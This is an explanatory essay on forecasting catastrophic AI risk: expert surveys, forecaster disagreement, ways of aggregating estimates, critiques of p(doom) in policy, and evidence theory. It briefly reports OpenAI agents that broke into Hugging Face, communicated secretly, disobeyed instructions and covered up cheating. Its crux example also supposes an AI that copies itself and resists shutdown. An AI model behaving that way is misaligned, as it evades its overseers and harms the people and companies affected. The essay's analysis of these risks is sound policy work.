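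The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%, assuming organizations add no new safeguards. With "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, the average without new safeguards was 21.5%.

The 21.5% figure is about 70 times the 0.3% that the institute's experts gave for 2030, but much of the difference comes from the definitions. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity. The institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is closer to the MIT definition, and the experts' implied probability for that question is 15% by 2031, which is not far from 21.5%.

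The MIT definition also has problems. MIT FutureTech's scale has ten categories of harm, and experts were to use whichever gave the highest level. "Severe" financial losses run up to $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The 24 risks overlap, so readers cannot add up their probabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

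Strict definitions make forecasts easier to check, but they can exclude events that readers care about. The institute's median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. A reader who wanted to know whether governments would act against dangerous models might well have counted it.

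### Why forecasters disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why 22 people had such different estimates of AI risk. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The two groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

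The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

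Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by about 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. In a made-up example, a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 20%. They ask whether testers will find an AI by 2030 that can copy itself and resist shutdown. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of this and would raise their risk estimate to 0.5% if it happened. The expert thinks there is a 70% chance and would raise theirs to 23%.

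These numbers imply that if testers find nothing, the sceptic's estimate should fall to about 0.06% and the expert's to 13%. This is because a person's present estimate must equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A discovery would raise both estimates and widen the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to 22.5, whereas a clean result would narrow it to about 13.

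The real cruxes were weaker. One of the best would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points. One of the strongest was much like the made-up one and concerned whether METR (an organization that evaluates AI systems) or a similar group would find such dangerous capabilities. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, though often discussed, did poorly.

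Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to reason from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

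The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments with many steps did little to persuade the sceptics, who said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Both groups therefore have good reason to support testing, even though they expect different results. One sceptic wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk is "frighteningly high".

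In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic way to find good questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as a world population below 5,000), then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. Interviewees could also say what would matter next if an event happened, which produces a branching tree. McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions that can be settled objectively.

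Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast of extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The ranking depends on how much a forecaster expects to learn, so an extremely unlikely event gets a low score even if it would greatly change the forecast. A score of 100% would mean that knowing whether the event happens is as informative as knowing whether AI will cause extinction.

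The highest score was 6.3%, for a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The second highest was 3.6%, for a question about whether AI systems would take away people's control over their own affairs, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. These results are tentative because there were only eight forecasters, and nobody will know whether they would revise their estimates as they predicted until events settle the questions.

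McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it depends on how far a belief moves, whereas Howard's measure depends on whether a decision improves. In the made-up example, a discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%, but the estimate would have to reach about 0.7% to justify the illustrative monitor. The discovery would therefore be worth nothing to the sceptic for that decision. A question that moved someone from 0.6% to 0.8% would score much lower but could change what they did.

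### Forecasting smaller harms

Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the institute's dashboard, which follows this approach by tracking cyberattacks, epidemics and other harms of various sizes as well as global catastrophes. An event can reach a given size through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. For example, $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths.

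Each week, four leading AI models search the web and give probabilities with short explanations. The dashboard shows the median. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models gave higher probabilities than the human experts, especially for the later dates. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

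People can test the models by checking their frequent forecasts of smaller harms. If those forecasts prove calibrated, the models' method has some support. People can check the human panel's forecasts in the same way. For example, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

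But accuracy about small harms might not carry over to the largest. Past cyberattacks may be a reasonable guide to slightly bigger ones, since attackers use similar methods and defenders have similar weaknesses. Permanent loss of control to a superintelligent system might have no smaller version. In that case, a model could be perfectly calibrated on every observable harm and still be badly wrong about extinction.

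Sources also disagree somewhat about how well AI forecasts ordinary events. The institute found that a model had matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. But in Metaculus's comparisons up to May 2026, professional forecasters still beat individual bots. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Policymakers would most like to use AI for conditional questions, since these are about what follows from a choice. The models can also read the human panel's published forecasts while searching the web, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

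### One outlier among ten forecasters

A group's forecast depends on the method used to combine its members' estimates. If nine forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, the mean is about 2.1%, the median is 0.1%, and the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten estimates) is about 0.17%.

The monitor in the worked example is worth building only if the starting probability is at least 0.7%. A government that used the mean of the ten forecasts would build it and expect to gain about $51 billion before running costs, but one that used their median or geometric mean would not build it.

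When one person is unsure which theory of a risk is right, the expected loss depends on the mean of the theories' probabilities, weighted by the person's confidence in each. Suppose a minister is 90% confident in a theory on which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and 10% confident in a rival theory on which it is 20%. In 1,000 such situations, the first theory would be right in 900, with about one catastrophe, and the second would be right in 100, with 20. That makes about 21 catastrophes in total, a mean risk of 2.1%. If each catastrophe cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be about $210 billion per situation. The median risk is only 0.1%, and it would stay the same even if catastrophe were certain under the rival theory.

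Large gaps between the mean and the median are common when a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. Suppose it requires four steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The mean probability of catastrophe is 50% to the fourth power, or about 6%. But the median is 0.8%, because all four steps are likely in just one of the 16 possible combinations. That combination accounts for about two-thirds of the expected loss. The forecaster is probably in a low-risk world but should act on 6% until there is some way to tell which world it is.

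Averaging other people's forecasts requires a further judgment about how reliable and independent they are. A simple mean of ten forecasts treats each person as equally likely to be right, which the minister may have no reason to believe. The outlier might be a crank or the only one who has worked on the problem. The nine might have reached their view separately or all read the same report. If each of them had found a different piece of reassuring evidence, someone who knew all of it might reasonably give a probability below 0.1%.

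The outlier doesn't need much credit to affect the decision, however. If the minister gives a weight of w to the 20% forecast and the rest to 0.1%, the combined probability reaches 0.7% when

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.1% = 0.7%,

which gives a w of about 3%. To reject the monitor, the minister would have to be at least 97% confident in the majority's figure.

People who prefer the median worry about careless or exaggerated forecasts. In a simple mean of ten forecasts, one person can raise the result by ten percentage points by claiming that catastrophe is certain. The geometric mean is less sensitive to high forecasts, but a single tiny one can lower it a lot.

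| Ten forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 20% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 100% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Nine at 1%, one at one in a billion | 0.9% | 1% | 0.2% |

In the second row, one extreme answer raises the mean above the restriction's 10% threshold. In the third, one confident optimist pulls the geometric mean below the monitor's threshold, though the other nine forecasters are above it. A government using such forecasts would do better to see all ten estimates and the reasons for them than any single summary.

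In their published surveys, the institute usually reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, so some of the difference between their results may come from the choice of statistic. A median of 2% also doesn't show how far above 2% the panel's higher estimates are, and those estimates matter most for expected loss.

### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress and were too optimistic about climate technology. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

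A single surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them should happen. Repeated mistakes in the same direction are more serious, and in 2026 the institute concluded that experts were still underestimating AI progress.

The results don't help much in deciding between a 0.12% and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. Superforecasters and experts did equally well on the near-term questions, so neither group has earned more trust on the long-term ones. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, and one side may have a better record by then. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should affect anyone's forecasts for 2100.

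The mistakes about AI progress do matter for the catastrophe forecasts, because the panel thinks that the risk depends on how fast AI improves. For a rough estimate of how much they matter, suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. The experts' unconditional 2% for 2050 is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, as if they gave rapid progress a 25% chance. Their 0.3% for 2030 implies almost the same weight. If they should have given rapid progress 50% instead, the forecast for 2050 would rise from 2% to 3%, and the one for 2030 from 0.3% to about 0.5%. (Progress could also fall between the two scenarios, and medians don't combine exactly like this.)

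At the illustrative monitor's threshold of 0.7%, this correction doesn't change the decision for 2050, because even the slow-progress forecast of 1% exceeds the threshold. It could change the decision for 2030, but only for someone who thinks the chance of rapid progress is above about two-thirds. The panel could also be wrong about how dangerous rapid progress would be. An AI's medal in mathematics doesn't test that judgment, and the error in it might be much larger.

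## The case against using catastrophe probabilities in policy

Nobody can yet check the panel's judgment of how dangerous rapid progress would be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further, arguing that nobody can justify any probability of extinction by AI and that governments should keep such numbers out of policy. They make this argument mainly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an AI as Normal Technology essay they published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026.

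In a new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor address the people who receive AI risk estimates, especially policymakers, who are used to forecasts from validated methods. They want officials to ask for the evidence behind these estimates, as officials would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They write that they don't suspect forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and don't expect AI safety advocates to stop using percentages.

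### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: past frequencies, a reliable model, or the forecaster's record on other questions.

Frequencies work best when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as the next coin toss resembles the last, for example. Resemblance is a matter of degree. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock argued that forecasters considering whether Greece would leave could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was.

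A good model can provide a probability when there are no past frequencies to use. A poker player who holds four hearts and swaps the fifth card can calculate, without having watched a single game, that the chance of drawing another heart is 9 in 47, or about 19%. For AI, people have tried to predict what a machine with human abilities would require by assuming that it needs about as many computations as the brain performs, and then estimating that number. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both the assumption and the estimate. Even if both were right, they wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the machine.

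Models have a further limit when the risk is very small. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out, the chance that an assessment is mistaken often matters more than the assessment. Suppose a model estimates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from guesses about how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the risk is if it is, and no model can provide those numbers.

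Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is also a poor reason to trust their estimate. Someone with an excellent record on elections would persuade nobody by predicting an alien landing, because skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other. They also calculate that a record of any realistic length would fail to reveal that a forecaster overestimates very rare events. In the explanations forecasters wrote for the 2022 tournament, they found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe people out.

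### The comparison with asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, although no astronomer has seen one do so. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. In a hypothetical example, if impacts of a certain energy happened once a year and each tenfold increase in energy made them five times rarer, an impact with a million times the energy would happen about once in 15,600 years. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture. The extrapolation is trustworthy because the system is purely physical.

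Harford attempts something similar for AI by suggesting that forecasters start with smaller AI losses. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows how this can go wrong when people are part of the system. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between how many people an attack kills and how often attacks that deadly occur. When titotal extends this trend to the death of the whole human race, the result is a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years.

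titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The trend holds over about three powers of ten and would have to continue for another seven. Its exponent, which measures how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. A trend in deaths caused by AI would have far fewer data behind it, and would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people are worried about.

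However, the asteroid estimate leaves out something a government needs to know. Physics gives the chance that a large asteroid will head for Earth, but not the chance that people could deflect it, and titotal points out that nobody has a reliable empirical way to estimate that. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, suggests leaving people's response out of the forecast, so that astronomers estimate the risk if nobody acts and governments then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. The reader doubts that this works for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Another reader replies that people separate safety from function all the time.

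The p in the threshold formula is the probability of catastrophe without the action under consideration. But some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or curb the technology, as a comment published with Hanania's essay observes. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% because they expect strict regulation, and would otherwise have given 12%. A minister deciding whether to regulate would need the 12%, and would be wrong to treat the 2% as a reason not to.

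*AI as Normal Technology*, a longer 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses an asteroid to make a different point. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it was on course to hit was already a fact, which further measurements settled. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would do little to resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, with disastrous results) in the same class as YR4. They call such risks speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is.

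If they are right about this, the case for monitoring becomes stronger. A 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep measuring the asteroid YR4. The astronomers had a validated method for estimating that chance, but looking again was valuable because new measurements could change the estimate.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Because people can't ignore a forecast once a government acts on it, an official who restricts open AI models has to give their developers a reason. A forecaster's 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't count as one unless the forecaster can explain it.

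Narayanan and Kapoor think the dispute over California's AI safety bill supports this argument. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. But in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the two report that many scholars and advocates of technological progress opposed it mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority by acting on grounds that would convince only people who already shared the bill's assumptions.

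People who exchange probability estimates can also misunderstand one another without noticing. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vaguely as before.

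The legitimacy argument depends partly on the claim that nobody can justify the estimates. If a group of forecasters had been right about hundreds of similar risks, their record would be a justification most people could accept, even if the forecasters couldn't explain their method. The argument also considers only the freedom of those whom regulation would restrict. Reasonable people might equally refuse to let companies expose them to a risk of death that nobody can measure, and a government that doesn't intervene has to justify that choice to them.

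One AI as Normal Technology reader asks what would happen if a large share of national-security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within a year at 5%. These experts would have no better reference class than AI forecasters have, but no sensible government would dismiss them. That seems right, though the government would presumably respond to the 5% by urgently asking why the experts thought so, and would then base its policy on troop movements, threats and the state of the arsenals.

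AI policy can also start from reasons of this kind. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which shares the scepticism about numbers, recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each. It cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating, which is worrying whether or not they did so by their own choice. A government could use that incident to justify compulsory testing without mentioning extinction. But the incident alone couldn't justify halting a class of training runs at a cost of $0.5 trillion, because someone would still have to judge how likely such behaviour is to end in catastrophe.

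### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are inflated. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily conclude that it might also be extremely dangerous. Within the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that worries about such risks, so it too may attract people with high estimates. If election forecasters always favoured incumbents, the results would soon reveal their bias, but there are no similar results against which to check forecasts of extinction.

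Some critics suspect commercial motives instead. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers them with a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against a plot to raise share prices, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't allege one. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a follow-up essay in AI as Normal Technology, they suggest that the warnings are sincere but wrong. Academics also chose to enter the field, so Alexander's survey doesn't rule out the kind of selection Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

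Another part of the inflation argument is weaker. Under a common way of grading forecasts, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should therefore report the higher end. They specify in a footnote that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the range, although the median may be closer to what we would call the person's true belief. But policymakers need the mean, because expected loss depends on it.

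Biases also push estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and titotal notes that some avoid information that would frighten them. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each. Silver probably erred in treating the stages as independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was likely to survive the later ones. Forecasters who split an AI catastrophe into many steps can make the same mistake.

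The wording of a question may matter more than any of this. titotal describes a survey in which researchers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. When the researchers gave the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be badly wrong, but the survey can't show which.

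Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a reasonable case for distrusting the estimates and a weaker one for thinking they are all too high. They also don't say how inflated the estimates are. If an estimate of 10% is ten times too high, the true figure of 1% still justifies the illustrative monitor, but if it is a hundred times too high, the monitor is not justified. The restriction that halved the risk of extinction had a threshold of only one in 80,000, so it would be justified even if the 10% estimate were a thousand times too high.

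### What Narayanan and Kapoor would allow

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is narrower than their essay's title might suggest. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction by AI, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. The mathematician Gowers made such a private decision when he joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He says he joined because he didn't know how worried he should be.

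Narayanan and Kapoor support using forecasts of milestones in policy, such as AI's economic effects or its performance on particular tests, because forecasters can build a track record on these. But the outcome has to be clear and relevant. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. They also want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and policymakers to ignore surveys that simply report researchers' combined answers.

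Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject expected-value reasoning in general either. In the AI as Normal Technology follow-up, they endorse its use for pandemics and cite a 2019 report that warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. World output was then about $11,000 per person, so a 5% loss is about $550. If $2 prevented the whole loss, the spending would pay for itself at a yearly probability of about 0.4%, even without counting the deaths. They accept this ordinary threshold argument for pandemics but not for extinction by AI.

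They want governments to choose AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives many examples, and the table groups some of them by their likely effects.

| Policy | If AI develops gradually | If superintelligence arrives | Narayanan and Kapoor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems | Helps | Helps | Adopt |
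| Open model releases, more competition between developers | Spreads power and defences more widely | Could make the AI harder to control | Pursue cautiously for now |
| Licences for developers, export controls, bans on open models | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Might help to contain the AI | Reject |

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk, but they also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. Several readers of *AI as Normal Technology* object, asking how the two can be confident about restrictions when the risk is so uncertain. One asks why a policy should have to help if the risk is negligible, but not have to help if the risk is high.

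Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that the burden of proof falls on people who want the state to restrict others' freedom. Those people have to justify their estimates and address the suspicion that those estimates are inflated, while opponents of the restriction don't have to show that the risk is low. The essay therefore sets aside the possible causes of underestimation.

A burden of proof determines what to do when neither side can prove its case, but it isn't evidence that a restriction would be needless or harmful, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue for that separately in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that licences would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect everyone who relied on them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in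 the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study safety.

In the threshold formula, p > C/(rL), these are claims about r, the share of expected loss that an action removes. If a restriction increases the risk, r is negative and no probability of catastrophe can justify it. This is a better argument against licences than doubt about p(doom), because it would hold even if everyone agreed that p(doom) was 10%. But it is also a claim about how a policy would affect an event with no precedent. Past software failures are a reasonable guide to ordinary AI but a much poorer guide to a system that could escape human control.

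The table of policies also supports the forecasters' point that every policy relies on some judgment of probability, stated or not. Encouraging open models helps if AI develops gradually but could be disastrous if superintelligence arrives. Licences have roughly the opposite effects. Neither policy is robust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open models, at least for now. Their principle about freedom explains why they reject licences, but to recommend open models they must also think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive before policymakers can change course.

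The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI can't do. If that is right, policymakers may have little time to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and that in theory someone could one day produce a sound estimate for extinction by AI. Some defenders of p(doom) suppose that they reject such probabilities on principle, but they largely agree with Scott Alexander, who has argued against that position. They object to the estimates that exist now and to their use in public policy. One reader offers a harder case for their view, in which people receive reliable but vague news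 that aliens will arrive in 20 years. Nobody could calculate the danger, but it would still be foolish not to prepare. AI is somewhere between this case and the unsupported forecast of an alien landing, because several companies are openly trying to build systems that can do their own researchers' jobs.

### Where monitoring fits

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The three had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. All five could still agree, without first settling on a probability of catastrophe, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training,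 and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to improve AI rapidly.

They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this restriction, as well as the restriction of compulsory disclosure, because everyone has access to the reasons for them, which are that today's systems are unreliable and tests often miss their faults.

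Their criterion does exclude some monitoring, however, because it requires a policy to be helpful even if the risk is negligible. If the illustrative monitor costs $1 billion to run, it would fail the criterion unless it brought some other benefit, whereas a defender of thresholds would still build it at a probability of 1%. Tests that also found $2 billion worth of ordinary security flaws would qualify, but tests that could only detect an AI preparing to take over the world would have to be almost free.

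A bigger conflict is over what to do after an alarm. In the worked example, an alarm justifies the restriction if the starting probability was 1%, but not if it was 0.1%. A government that refuses to use any starting probability therefore can't tell whether to act.

Much stronger evidence would remove the difficulty. If a finding were 10,000 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, it would raise a starting probability of 0.1% to 91% and one of 0.01% to 50%. Both results are far above the 10% threshold, so people who disagreed about p(doom) could still agree on the restriction, and the government could explain it to those affected. But evidence that strong may come only when the danger is far advanced. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

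## Separating plausibility from probability

If the evidence about an AI catastrophe is as thin as Narayanan and Kapoor think, experts could report how thin it is along with their estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to do so. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance. His method comes from evidence theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book that built on the statistician Arthur Dempster's work.

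### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn imagines someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. How strongly should that person expect a star?

In evidence theory, belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, unlike a degree of belief in the ordinary sense, which is a probability. Only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the proposition. Two faces are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. Lohn calculates the probability from only the three faces that the person has seen, one of which has a star, so it is 1/3, or 33%. If all six faces were visible, belief, plausibility and probability would be the same number.

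An expert on AI can give a similar answer as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is their certainty that there won't be one, and I is their ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in the catastrophe is C, its plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates its probability as C/(C + N). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn uses the example of 25%, the concerned group's initial estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. It could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which is like a four-sided die with every face visible and a star on one of them. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is like a thousand-sided die of which someone has seen four faces, one with a star. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% with the four-sided die and 99.7% with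 the thousand-sided die, although the belief in the second case is only 0.1%. Seeing a fifth face of the thousand-sided die would change the probability estimate to 20% or 40%, whereas the estimate for the four-sided die can't change because every face has been seen.

Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. In that case they would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts this was the case, because the groups gave different reasons for their views, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong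 the evidence is that it won't.

### Combining experts who disagree

Evidence theory is most useful when people know more about the reliability of their sources than about the event itself. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies an 80% belief that he did it but no belief that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a 60% chance that both witnesses are reliable, but they can't both be if there was only one killer.

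Analysts can handle this conflict in several ways. Dempster's rule removes the 60% and scales up what remains, which gives a 50% belief in Mustard's guilt. Yager's rule counts the 60% as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 20%.

Lohn then applies the rules to two imaginary AI experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. An analyst might also assume the second meaning but consider each expert only 30% reliable, and so move 70% of each triplet into ignorance.

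| Meaning of the remainder | Belief and plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief and plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The same two statements can therefore lead to a belief anywhere between 3% and 32%. The 4.2% result is lower than either expert's estimate because, when there is no ignorance, Dempster's rule treats any estimate below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started from a risk of 1% and independent findings had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, 4.2% would be far too low, since Bayes' rule would combine the findings into a probability of about 81%.

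Neither rule is suitable for experts who have read the same articles, since both would count the evidence twice. For such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, this method takes the geometric mean of each number in their triplets and rescales the results. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, pooling leaves ignorance at 70%, whereas Dempster's rule would reduce it to 50% even if both had the same evidence.

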